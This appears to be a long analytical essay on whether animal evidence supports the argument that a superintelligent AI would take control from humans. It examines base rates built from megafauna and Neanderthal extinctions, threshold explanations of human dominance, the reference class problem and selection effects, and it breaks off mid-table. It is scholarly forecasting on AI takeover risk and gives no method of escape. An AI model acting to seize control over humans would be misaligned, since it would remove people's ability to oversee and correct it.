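E. coli is a more extreme case than ants because it has no neurons. It is a single cell that lives mainly in the intestines of mammals and birds. As it swims, it compares the chemicals around it with those it sensed a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often when conditions are improving. In good conditions it can divide every 20 minutes. Most strains are harmless, but some cause food poisoning or infections of the bladder and blood, and many of these strains have become resistant to antibiotics.

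E. coli shows that a species can be successful, in the sense of being numerous, widespread and hard to get rid of, without any intelligence. But it doesn't control the fate of the animals it lives in, because it affects them without deciding anything about them. Cyanobacteria likewise didn't control the fate of other species when they filled the air with oxygen. The success of E. coli is therefore compatible with the second species argument.

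Humans have complete control over some populations of E. coli but almost none over the species as a whole. Scientists have altered some strains to make human insulin since the late 1970s, and the people who keep these bacteria decide whether they live or die. Since 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have bred 12 populations for tens of thousands of generations, freezing samples along the way so that they can revive the ancestors of the current bacteria. But nobody could remove wild E. coli from the intestines of all the people and animals that carry it.

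### Comparing animals in pairs

We can also test the ranking rule on pairs of nonhuman species, such as Carlsmith's chimpanzees and mice. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to have dominated them in any sense. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the same example with beetles instead of moths.

In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, gjm, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, looks for cases beyond what he calls "a sample size of 1". In his example, chimpanzees treat leopards nothing like the way humans treat chimpanzees, and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees. He says he knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less smart ones, wipe out those that threaten them or control the local ecosystem. He adds that he is no expert and would welcome corrections.

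The leopard is the best of these examples because chimpanzees have a good reason to control leopards, which attack them. A defender of the ranking rule could say that elephants have never had a reason to control moths, since the two rarely want the same thing. Chimpanzees fight back against leopards, and observers have seen a group surround a leopard's den and kill a cub. But they have never cleared leopards from a forest, as people have cleared wolves and bears from much of Europe.

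At Ngogo in Uganda, however, chimpanzees hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the local monkey population collapsed. This is probably the closest a nonhuman ape has come to dominating a less intelligent species. But the chimpanzees were hunting for meat, and predators with much smaller brains, such as cats and rats, have also caused local prey populations to collapse on many islands.

The ranking rule is false as a rule about every pair, because there are many clear exceptions. The weaker claim that the more intelligent party usually controls the other gets nearly all of its support from pairs in which humans are the more intelligent party, because in pairs without humans, the more intelligent party hardly ever seems to control the other.

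### The threshold rule

The main reply to all these examples is the threshold rule, under which intelligence brings control only above a certain level, which only humans have reached so far. A plane rolling down the runway at 60 miles an hour is no higher off the ground than one rolling at 30, but speed still matters for flight. Similarly, chimpanzees, whales and elephants may all be so far below the threshold that differences in their intelligence don't affect how much control they have. If so, their failure to control other species isn't evidence about what happens above it.

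gjm himself concludes something close to this. He suggests that humans differ qualitatively from other animals, and that animals on the smarter side of that divide win against those on the other side. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* draws a similar idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who listed eight major transitions in the history of life, including the origin of sexual reproduction and, last, human language. Language affected only one species, while the other seven transitions affected thousands or more. The essay argues that including language seems bizarre only to someone who thinks of intelligence as a continuous spectrum.

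The reply is good because it explains both why humans control gorillas and why chimpanzees don't control leopards, which the ranking rule can't do. But it also means that whales, elephants and octopuses no longer count as evidence about the effects of high intelligence, so only the human case is left. Anyone can fit a threshold to a single success after the fact by setting it just below that case. How much the human case should raise our confidence in such a rule depends partly on how plausible the rule was beforehand.

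It is also unclear what the threshold consists of. One commenter on gjm's post thought that intelligence became much more useful once it allowed a species to make better weapons than other animals have, and another replied that a bow and arrow would be enough. Someone else put shelter and food storage first, with weapons as a consequence. Several commenters chose the ability to build up knowledge over generations, which is also at the top of gjm's list. On that view, the threshold may not be a level of individual intelligence.

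### Whether there is another threshold above humans

The threshold rule, if true, explains why a species above the threshold controls species below it. It doesn't show that humans would lose control to AI, because humans are already above the threshold and a more intelligent machine would be too. To conclude that the machine would take control, a proponent has to add either that the more intelligent party takes control whenever both are above the threshold, or that there is a second, higher threshold that machines would cross and humans would not. Comparing animal species can't test either claim, because humans are the only living species above the threshold.

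gjm thinks there might be another such divide between humans and AI, but calls it "a genuinely open question". He has seen no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that there is one. One of the commenters agrees that nobody knows where the next threshold lies.

Another commenter argues that AI can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't. Humans already do, he says, so AI could differ only in speed. But a large enough difference in speed might be decisive. One reader imagines being awake one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and thinks events would overwhelm him within a few of his own days. Others add that an AI could copy itself in minutes, whereas training a human expert takes decades, and that it could be an expert in every field at once.

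The either-or argument also oversimplifies chimpanzees, which, as gjm points out, do teach one another a few things. If humans differ from them mainly in how much knowledge they pass on and how reliably, then a difference of degree was enough for humans to dominate chimpanzees, and one might be enough for AI to dominate humans too. But this shows only that a further threshold is possible. gjm expects AI to be much better than humans at accumulating knowledge, but doubts that this would matter as much as the difference between accumulating knowledge and hardly accumulating any.

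The lack of any known threshold above humans is not much reassurance either. Five million years ago, an observer could have studied every intelligent animal on Earth and found none that controlled the fate of another species. The observer might well have concluded that intelligence never leads to such control, even though the descendants of one African ape would later gain it.

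## How the base rate changes with the species counted

A base rate taken from the animal record depends on which animals you count. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several choices and got rates from zero to 67 percent. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this for superhuman AI. He described the work as rough and asked readers not to treat his numbers as final.

He asked what typically happens when a species appears that is much more intelligent than those before it, and measured two outcomes. The share of other species that die out because of the new species gives him a prior for AI causing human extinction. The share of available resources that the new species takes gives him a prior for how much of humanity's resources AI would control.

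Besides humans, the obvious species to count, Freitas-Groff averaged over the great apes and over all primates, many of which have large frontal lobes and use tools. He did this because other intelligent species have, as far as he knows, caused no extinctions. He added invasive mammals, such as the rats and cats that people have carried to islands, because they suddenly bring abilities that the local species have never faced, even if they are no more intelligent than those species.

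Freitas-Groff also drew estimates from past inventions, faulty products, states and companies, and other threats to humanity, but he gave the species figures the most weight. One of his reasons is that many arguments about AI are arguments about intelligence in general. If intelligence pushes any agent to gather resources, it should have pushed intelligent animals to do so too, and we can check their record to see whether it did.

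### From 50 percent to 0.11 percent

Freitas-Groff's central example is the loss of the megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, ground sloths and giant kangaroos. Researchers often set the minimum weight at about 45 kilograms. According to earlier research he cites, about 50 percent of megafauna species died out after humans arrived. There are eight living great ape species, including humans, and he assigns no extinctions to the other seven, so the average per species is 50 percent divided by 8, or 6.25 percent. Averaged over about 450 primate species, the figure falls to 0.11 percent.

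He repeated the calculation for other groups of victims, and for genera (groups of closely related species) instead of species:

| What died out, or may die out | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

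All the numbers in a row describe the same extinctions. In the first row, the largest is 450 times the smallest only because Freitas-Groff divided by different numbers of primates. Counting genera instead of species nearly triples the great ape figure, mainly because the great apes belong to only four genera. The result also depends on how zoologists classify orangutans, which has nothing to do with AI or the megafauna. Zoologists recognised two orangutan species until 2017, when they decided that a small population in Sumatra was a third. Before then, the same method would have divided by seven great ape species and given 7.1 percent.

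The figures for invasive mammals are lower. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a given local bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it. For invasive mammals in general, Freitas-Groff estimates that one species eventually wipes out about 0.3 percent of other species. Although invasive mammals are a poor model of a superintelligence, this estimate is much closer to an ordinary base rate than the ape figures are, because it is based on many different invaders that caused extinctions in many places.

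Freitas-Groff then averaged the species estimates. He weighted them equally by default, but gave less weight to near-duplicates and sometimes more to an estimate he found especially convincing. For the first fifty years after the newcomer appears, the ordinary weighted average is about 7 percent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together instead of adding the probabilities, is about 0.5 percent. (Another of his tables gives 8 and 0.9 percent.) The geometric mean is lower because very small estimates reduce it much more. For example, the ordinary average of 50 percent and 0.11 percent is about 25 percent, but their geometric mean is about 3 percent.

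The fifty-year figures also depend on how fast AI would act, since humans took thousands of years to do their damage. Freitas-Groff gives weight to two possibilities. If AI moved at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. If the effect depends on the amount of computation, AI might get through the equivalent of human prehistory in that time and have the full effect. How much weight to give each possibility is a judgment about machines that he could not have got from counting species.

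The results for resources vary even more. Freitas-Groff puts humans' share at 50 percent of land and 15 percent of the Earth's whole surface. Humans and their domesticated animals make up 4 percent of the weight of all animals and 0.016 percent of the weight of all living things. The largest of these shares is about 3,000 times the smallest, even before he divides by any number of apes. His weighted average for the first fifty years is 6 percent, and his geometric mean is 0.014 percent.

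### What dividing by eight assumes

Dividing by eight gives the base rate for a great ape species picked at random. The second species argument is about a machine that exceeds humans, so a random ape is the wrong comparison. For a newly discovered orangutan species, 6.25 percent would, if anything, be far too high an estimate of the harm it would do to other large animals, but for a species more intelligent than humans it could be far too low.

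Freitas-Groff's calculation can also be written as a product of two numbers:

*chance of extinction = chance that AI resembles humans in whatever made them so destructive × share of species that humans wiped out*

Counting only humans makes the first number 100 percent, counting eight species makes it 12.5 percent, and counting 450 makes it about 0.2 percent. Someone who thought it was 40 percent would get a 20 percent chance of extinction. Critics and proponents of the second species argument disagree mostly about this number, which doesn't depend on how many apes there are.

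Dividing does correct the mistake of ignoring the clever animals that never became dominant. If we knew only that a new and fairly intelligent ape had appeared, one in eight might be a sensible guess at its chance of turning out like us. But the argument assumes much more than this about the AI. Freitas-Groff recognises the problem, writing that humans may be a special case but are probably also the most intelligent species, so a superintelligence could be more dangerous to humans than humans have been to other animals. He leans slightly towards thinking his species figures are too low, but adds that they could be too high because humans may get to design the AI.

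The second number in the product is uncertain too, because it depends on which victims resemble humans. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000, a loss of 81 percent. Very few mammals weighing between 1 and 9 kilograms died out. Humans, like the victims, are large and slow to breed. But there are more than eight billion humans, on every continent, and unlike victims such as ground sloths, they can recognise a threat and organise against it.

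The extinction rate also varied by continent. According to Freitas-Groff, humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 percent of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. He compares this to the worry that AI might improve too quickly for people to adjust. The usual explanation is that African and Asian animals had evolved alongside human ancestors and had time to adapt to them. Svenning and colleagues say it is unclear what form this adaptation took, and that earlier human relatives may have already killed off the most vulnerable species in Africa and Eurasia. If so, the figure for those continents is low partly because the count starts after those extinctions, and gradual contact with humans was more dangerous than it appears.

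### Why extinction is a poor measure of control

Gorillas are the standard example of a species under human control, but they survive, so they don't count toward the rate at which humans drive other species extinct. Likewise, humans would not count as extinct if AI kept some of them alive in a reserve, but few people would say that those humans controlled their own future.

Cattle can be counted as either a species lost or a species saved, because their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, but more than a billion of its domesticated descendants are alive today. Either way, farmers decide when nearly all of these animals breed and die.

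Extinction can also happen without anyone being in control. The people who hunted mammoths could not have known how many were left, and probably no one decided to wipe them out. The 50 percent figure is therefore evidence about how destructive a new species can be, and only indirectly about control.

Counting resources has a similar flaw. Forest that people have left to gorillas counts as land that humans have not taken, although a government could open it to loggers next year. Freitas-Groff recognizes that neither outcome captures everything people fear. He thinks the risk of a permanent loss of human control lies somewhere between his estimates for extinction and for resources. With all his reference classes combined, the extinction estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070 and the resource estimates from 5 to 60 percent, which is compatible with almost any view short of near-certainty.

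### Whether humans killed the megafauna

The 50 percent figure also rests on the assumption that humans caused the extinctions. Researchers have argued about this for more than 200 years. The main alternative explanation is climate change, since many of the animals disappeared around the end of the last ice age.

Svenning and colleagues make a strong case against climate as the cause of these extinctions. The last ice age was no more severe than several earlier ones, which the same kinds of animals had survived. Elephants and their relatives had lived through repeated swings in climate, for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, before they vanished from both. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical regions, not on the edge of the ice. The timing of the losses also fits the spread of humans. Most of Australia's losses came between 60,000 and 40,000 years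 ago, the Americas' began after 20,000 years ago, and New Zealand's giant birds lasted until about 600 years ago.

Species that survived also provide evidence. A population's past size leaves traces in the DNA of its living members, and Bergman and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used these traces to reconstruct the population histories of 139 large mammal species. More than 90 percent of the species declined sharply in prehistory, and the declines matched the spread of humans better than they matched changes in the climate. Bergman also co-wrote Svenning's review, so the two works are not fully independent.

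Archaeologists disagree more sharply about what hunters did. McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find* (2026) describes a study in which a team led by Ben Potter and James Chatters examined animal bones from 50 early sites across the Americas. They estimated that 83 to 88 percent of the food came from mammoths, giant ground sloths and other huge plant-eaters, though these animals were rare. Extinctions spread south after people did, from Alaska about 13,300 years ago to South America about 11,600 years ago. Potter considers hunting a major cause, and thinks a changing climate made the animals more vulnerable to it.

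In the same month, Metin Eren, David Meltzer and three colleagues took a very different view of the Clovis people, who lived in North America about 13,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found Clovis spear points with the remains of mammoths or their relatives at fifteen well-documented sites. Eren's team argues that archaeologists cannot tell whether people killed these animals or found them dead, according to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters* (2026). Eren concludes that no definitive evidence shows that humans contributed to these animals' extinction in North America.

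His objection weakens the argument from bones, including part of Potter's, because scavengers would also have brought home a lot of mammoth. It weakens the wider case much less, because that case rests on the timing of the losses, their bias towards large animals and the lack of similar losses in earlier ice ages, none of which scavenging can explain.

Most of southern Africa's large mammals survived, so we can track their share of human diets over a longer period. *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline* (Barkai, 2026) analysed 71 collections of bones that people left there over a quarter of a million years. Animals heavier than a tonne supplied about half of the meat in the oldest collections but only 8 percent in the most recent. We would expect this decline if hunters had slowly used up the largest prey. But most of the older sites are on the coast and most of the later ones inland,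 and Barkai treats depletion by humans as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Humans were probably the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, but how much the climate contributed in particular regions remains uncertain. *Destructive by nature?* (2025) mentions two sophisticated recent models that reached opposite conclusions, one that the climate was responsible and the other that humans were. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) still calls the South American evidence inconclusive, and *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) attributes part of the long dispute to a shortage of direct dates for when species died out.

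This uncertainty affects the base rate less than the choice of species does. If humans were responsible for only half of the losses, the figure for humans would drop from 50 to 25 percent, and the great ape average from 6.25 to about 3 percent. Settling the debate about mammoths might therefore change the estimate by a factor of two, whereas averaging over all primates instead of counting only humans changes it by a factor of 450.

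### Neanderthals and other human species

A reader of the study suggested to Freitas-Groff that humans facing AI might be less like mammoths than like another human species facing the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, because humans and AI would compete for many of the same resources. Freitas-Groff agreed that the comparison was interesting, and said he had looked into it and found loose claims that *Homo sapiens* wiped out many of its relatives. He thought climate was the better-supported explanation for most of those extinctions, with the possible exceptions of the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores. His rough guess was that *Homo sapiens* may have caused the extinction of one species out of about 18. This works out at 5.6 percent, close to his other averages, but he thought it too unclear to include as a separate class.

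The denominator of 18 is a bigger problem than the numerator of one. Any list of human species that long has to include some, such as *Homo habilis*, that disappeared about a million years before *Homo sapiens* existed, so they can't count as species that survived meeting it. At least four other kinds of human, all now extinct, were still alive around 100,000 years ago: Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. The rate is 25 percent if *Homo sapiens* was responsible for one of these four extinctions and 100 percent if it was responsible for all of them.

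Nobody knows which is closer, because even the best-studied case, the disappearance of the Neanderthals, is unresolved. They disappeared between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into Europe. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) sorts the proposed explanations into four groups that can overlap: the hazards of a small population, changes in the environment, competition with *Homo sapiens*, and interbreeding. The paper models interbreeding, with small groups of newcomers repeatedly arriving and having children with Neanderthals until little distinctively Neanderthal ancestry was left.

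Some of the Neanderthals' troubles began earlier. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) uses DNA and archaeological finds to argue that their range shrank, probably because of the climate. Most late European Neanderthals descended from a population that began to diversify in south-western France about 65,000 years ago, so they were genetically very similar. This may have left them more vulnerable to disease and inbreeding.

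Climate alone does not explain why the Neanderthals died out. According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025), their numbers fell while the territory that suited them stayed the same size or grew. This may be because scattered groups became trapped in poor areas and lost touch with one another, or because *Homo sapiens* had moved into the best places. There is no good evidence that the two species fought, but they could have competed without fighting.

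If the Neanderthals disappeared mainly through interbreeding, it is hard to say what they lost. Most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa have about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA, so some Neanderthals have billions of living descendants. Freitas-Groff decided not to count such absorption as extinction. But the Neanderthals did worse than gorillas in that they no longer exist as a people who could decide anything about their future.

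It is also unclear whether the Neanderthals lost to a more intelligent species. Their brains were at least as large as ours, and they made tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They therefore resemble humans facing AI more closely than other species do, but they are a less certain example of greater intelligence leading to dominance.

### The reference class problem

All of these calculations face what philosophers call the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class someone puts it in. The restaurant owner's two base rates, 60 and 30 percent, are a simple example.

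The problem is usually associated with defining probability as a frequency, which requires a class in which to count. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that other views of probability also have versions of it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster who calls 6.25 percent only a personal starting point still needs a reason to start there and not at 50 percent or 0.11 percent.

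The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. A doctor might use figures for women over 60 who smoke instead of figures for all adults. This advice doesn't settle much for AI, because the narrowest class that seems to fit, species at least as intelligent as humans, has only one member. Adding apes, then monkeys, then rats makes the class larger, but each step brings in species that are less like a superintelligence, and the class with the best statistics, invasive mammals, resembles AI least.

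The reference class problem is easier to manage when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer that predicts accidents for a million drivers can check whether its estimates are right on average for young drivers, for city drivers and for young drivers in cities, and correct them where they are not. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem in such cases but cannot solve it for a single individual. The arrival of superintelligence is a single event, at least for the people trying to predict it now, so nobody can check the estimate this way.

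Critics of this kind of forecasting complain that it turns into "reference-class tennis". One side cites the megafauna, the other cites chimpanzees, and they have the same argument they would have had without any numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has similarly complained that people appeal to a reference class to end a discussion and dismiss reasons for thinking the new case is different.

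Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about tennis informative but "not all that damning". He points to forecasting research in which people who start from similar past cases tend to do better than those who reason only from the details of the case at hand. He intends his figures as a starting point for discussion. He argues that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates can suggest a reasonable range even when people disagree about which class to use.

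The reply works better for restaurants than for AI, because the species estimates run from zero to 67 percent, a range too wide to rule out much. The spread in an opinion poll shrinks as pollsters interview more people, but this one depends on which classes Freitas-Groff chose to include. He could have lowered the average by adding parrots and dolphins, or raised it by leaving out the monkeys.

He is more convincing when he says that the exercise shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. Of the classes he examined, only the megafauna that humans wiped out gives a probability of extinction near or above one half, so anyone who takes a figure that high from the animal record is relying entirely on humans. Using 0.11 percent instead means assuming that a superintelligence is no more likely to resemble a human than to resemble any particular species of lemur.

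## What a single case can and cannot establish

If we count only humans, the animal record contains one trial and one success, which is a rate of 100 percent. That is too high as an estimate, because a single success would also be fairly likely if the true rate were, say, 60 percent. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem in the eighteenth century. His rule of succession gives the chance that the next trial succeeds after *s* successes in *n* trials:

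*chance of success next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)*

Suppose a trial is the appearance of a highly intelligent species, and a success is that species gaining control over others, even if this harms them. With one success in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of success as (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. Counting each of the eight great ape species as a trial lowers the estimate to 2/10, or 20 percent, and counting each of about 450 primate species lowers it to 2/452, or about 0.4 percent.

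### How much one trial adds

Laplace began by treating every possible success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After one success, each rate is weighted in proportion to its size. A rate of 80 percent gets twice the weight of a rate of 40 percent, because it was twice as likely to produce the success. The average of all the rates, weighted this way, is two thirds.

The 1 and the 2 in the formula have the same effect as adding two imaginary trials, one a success and one a failure. These hardly matter after thousands of real trials, but here there is only one real trial. The answer of two thirds therefore depends more on Laplace's starting assumption than on anything about humans. Two other starting assumptions that statisticians use give 75 percent and 100 percent for the same evidence.

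The estimate is also very uncertain. After one success in one trial, someone who accepts Laplace's starting assumption should be 95 percent sure that the true rate is between about 16 and 99 percent. The chance that the true rate is below a given value is that value squared, and 0.16 squared is about 0.025, so there is a 2.5 percent chance that the rate is below 16 percent. There is an equal chance that it is above 99 percent. Before any trial, the 95 percent interval ran from 2.5 to 97.5 percent, so one case has done little except make the lowest rates less likely. For one success among eight apes, the interval is about 3 to 48 percent.

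*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives an example of how weak a single observation is. Alice has spent her life in a prison cell and has never learned how many people live in any country, but she knows she comes from Wales. She starts with a probability of one half that Wales has more people than the United States, and the single observation that she is Welsh raises it to three quarters. Someone from Monaco could reach the same figure for Monaco. Both would have calculated correctly and still be leaning towards a false conclusion. The human case gives the same degree of support to the claim that intelligent species usually gain control, raising its probability from one half to three quarters before any correction for how we came to pick humans.

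### Why millions of species are not millions of trials

The millions of species that humans affect cannot be counted as separate successes in Laplace's formula, because the formula applies only to independent trials and these outcomes all depend on the same cause, humans. Counting a million species as a million successes in a million trials would give 99.9999 percent, but a larger count does not correct for a shared cause. Similarly, averaging a million readings from a thermometer that is two degrees too high gives a precise result that is still two degrees too high.

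Statisticians can work out how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth. If every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, then for estimating an average, *n* results are worth

*n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

independent results. When *r* is 0, a million results are worth a million. When *r* is 0.1 they are worth only ten, when it is 0.5 they are worth two, and when it is 1 they are worth one. Nobody has measured this correlation for human dominance, but the dominant species is the same in every pair, with the same brains, tools and institutions, so it must be close to 1.

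Biologists often face this problem because related species inherit their traits from the same ancestors. Nearly all of the roughly 7,000 mammal species have both hair and three small bones in the middle ear. A researcher who treated each species as a separate observation would find about 7,000 cases of the two traits occurring together, although each trait may have evolved only once, for its own reasons. *Inferring Methionine Sulfoxidation and serine Phosphorylation crosstalk from Phylogenetic analyses* calls this pattern "Darwin's scenario". According to Boyko and Beaulieu, the most widely used test for whether two such traits evolved together nearly always gives strong evidence of a link, even when single events in the distant past could explain the pattern.

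Critics of the second species argument also have to avoid counting related species as independent cases. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, discusses dolphins and humans, which both evolved large brains after their ancestors separated about 85 million years ago. Some scientists who hope to find intelligent aliens have treated such cases as independent signs that evolution favours intelligence. Lineweaver replies that both lineages inherited a head, a small brain and genes for adjusting it that had evolved over some 500 million years. Chimpanzees and humans separated much more recently, perhaps six or seven million years ago. The seven nonhuman great apes are therefore not seven independent failures, and the range of 3 to 48 percent is too narrow.

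### Choosing humans because they dominate

Laplace's formula also requires us to choose the trial without knowing how it turned out. People who worry about AI cite humans because humans dominate other species, so they chose the example for its outcome. Even if only one intelligent species in a thousand ever gained control, they would still cite one that had.

Choosing humans as the example because they dominate other species creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases enter the sample because of the outcome being studied. We can measure it with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If we would have picked a dominant species in any case, the probability that our example is dominant is 100 percent whether control is common or rare. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and Laplace's estimate returns from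 two thirds to the one half he would have given before any trial.

A similar problem affects the choice of intelligence as the explanation. Lineweaver considers a well-known graph on which brain size, adjusted for body size, rises over 200 million years along the line that leads to humans. Frank Drake, who began the radio search for alien civilisations, told him that the fossil record shows brains steadily improving. Lineweaver answers with a graph of noses. Elephants have longer noses than their relatives, so noses get steadily shorter as we trace elephants' ancestors back in time. This trend doesn't mean that evolution favours long noses in general. In most other lineages, noses stayed about the same size, as brains did. Any trait will show such a trend if we choose it because a living species has an extreme version of it.

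Humans are unusual in many ways besides intelligence. They sweat more than other primates, throw more accurately, cook their food and cooperate with strangers. Intelligence and these other traits occur together with dominance in only one species, so we can't tell from the human case alone which of them mattered. We have good reasons to think that intelligence mattered more than sweating, but they come from knowing what intelligence does.

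### Only a species that plans can ask

Another selection effect arises because only intelligent species can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine the argument that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. They describe two possible worlds. In one, intelligence like ours evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both worlds, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so the fact that it evolved on ours doesn't directly tell us which world we live in.

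Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Some methods favour theories that imply more observers. Brewer and colleagues show that with one of these methods, Alice in her cell could be 99.9 percent sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They reject this conclusion as far too strong. Under their own method, her existence is evidence only against theories that make it unlikely that anyone exists anywhere.

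The selection effect is weaker for dominance than for intelligence, because a species might be able to ask which species is dominant without controlling the others. People 50,000 years ago could probably have asked this without finding the answer obvious. But anyone who can survey the world's species and look up their populations almost certainly belongs to a species that already has great power over the rest.

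Evidence from other animals is less affected by this, since humans could have existed without octopuses or crows. In slides on the subject, Shulman suggests that the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants was relatively easy to evolve from an ancestor like a flatworm. He sees several ways to interpret this, and the animal evidence alone doesn't settle which is right. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve, it may be a hard step beyond the level of chimpanzees and crows, or the ancestor's brain may have been an unusually good starting point.

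### The origin of life as a parallel

Astronomers face a problem with the same structure when they estimate how easily life begins. Earth is the only known case, and a planet where life never began would have nobody on it to notice. Both facts weaken the inference, which many people have drawn from life's appearance soon after Earth became habitable, that life starts easily wherever conditions are right.

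Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how far this one case should change anyone's mind. They assumed that life has some constant chance *λ* of starting in each billion years on a planet like the young Earth. They also assumed that creatures able to wonder about it need a long time to evolve, so life on Earth had to start before a certain deadline or nobody would be here to ask. The probability of the evidence is then

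*(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))*

where *a* is the time life took to appear and *b* is the time it had before the deadline. The top line is the chance that life starts as early as it did, and the bottom line is the chance that it starts in time for observers to evolve. Dividing one by the other corrects for the selection effect.

In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic version, life appeared within the first 200 million of an available 3 billion years. If life starts easily, a start that early is almost certain. If life is extremely rare but did start within those 3 billion years, it was equally likely to start at any point in them, so the chance that it started in the first 200 million is one in 15. The evidence therefore favours an easy start by 15 to 1. In their conservative versions, life took 800 million of an available 900 million years, and the ratio is only 1.1 to 1. Another version gives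 a ratio of 300 to 1, but it requires life to have appeared within 10 million years, and they knew of no direct evidence for that.

Even with the optimistic ratio, the conclusion depended on the prior for *λ*. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors. One strongly favoured high values, another strongly favoured low values, and the third gave equal weight to every order of magnitude within a chosen range. With the first two, the posterior was almost the same as the prior. With the third, the evidence shifted the posterior towards life arising easily, but there was still a 12 percent chance that *λ* was less than one per billion years, and this chance grew if they extended the range to lower values.

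Astronomers have since learned more from the same case. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) estimated how long intelligence takes to evolve together with the rate at which life starts. Spiegel and Turner had tried a few fixed values for the time intelligence takes. Kipping also compared only the extremes, fast and slow, and found a minimum ratio in favour of a fast start that does not depend on anyone's prior for the rates. When life starts early enough, this minimum is Earth's habitable lifetime divided by twice the time life took to leave its first trace. With a lifetime of 5.3 billion years, undisputed fossils give about 3 to 1, and disputed chemical traces in older crystals give about 9 to 1. He also found weak odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were repeated.

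A newer genetic estimate puts the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping (2025) uses this date in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* and gets a ratio of 13 to 1 in favor of life starting quickly, just above the 10 to 1 that statisticians often treat as strong evidence. He warns that the date may not hold up and that planets like Earth may be rare. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also finds a ratio above 10, by arguing that we should assess the probabilities as they stood before life began, when no selection effect existed. Brewer and colleagues still conclude that life's early start on Earth does not rule out the possibility that life is rare.

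This work shows that one case can be informative, but nearly all the information came from how early life began, a detail that could have been different. The existence of life on Earth added very little. Likewise, the fact that humans dominate is the least informative part of the human case. The comparable detail would be how soon a species gains control once it is intelligent enough, and no one can measure that without first deciding how much intelligence is enough.

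Spiegel and Turner also calculated that finding life on Mars that had started independently would make very low values of *λ* far less probable, because humans could have existed in a solar system where life started only once. If another species, on a separate branch of life, had also gained control of other species, that would support the second species argument in the same way.

### Three explanations of human dominance

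The animal record can still help us choose between explanations if each makes some observations more likely than others. The main explanations are the ranking rule, the threshold rule and the view that human dominance was a historical accident. On the accident view, dominance required both intelligence and a great deal of luck, and most species as intelligent as humans would never have gained control.

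A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests something like the accident view, asking whether a mix of timing, luck, climate and resources helped a few groups of people start learning from one another much faster than other animals did. Another commenter agrees that luck played some part, since elephants and killer whales also pass on what they learn but may lack the right bodies to discover fire and farming.

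The strict ranking rule has already failed, since chimpanzees do not control leopards. A looser version might be that the more intelligent species has control in 90 percent of pairs. Suppose we check five pairs without humans and find no control in any of them. If the pairs were independent, the probability of this result under the looser rule would be 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. Since the animals are related, we might count the five pairs as only two, which raises the probability to one in 100. The probability of finding no control in these pairs is close to 1 under both the threshold rule and the accident view.

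The table shows what follows for someone who starts by giving each explanation the same probability. The numbers are only illustrations.

| | Before any evidence | Probability of the animal evidence | After the animal evidence | After counting the human case in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rule | 33% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 1% |
| Threshold rule | 33% | 95% | About 50% | About 90% |
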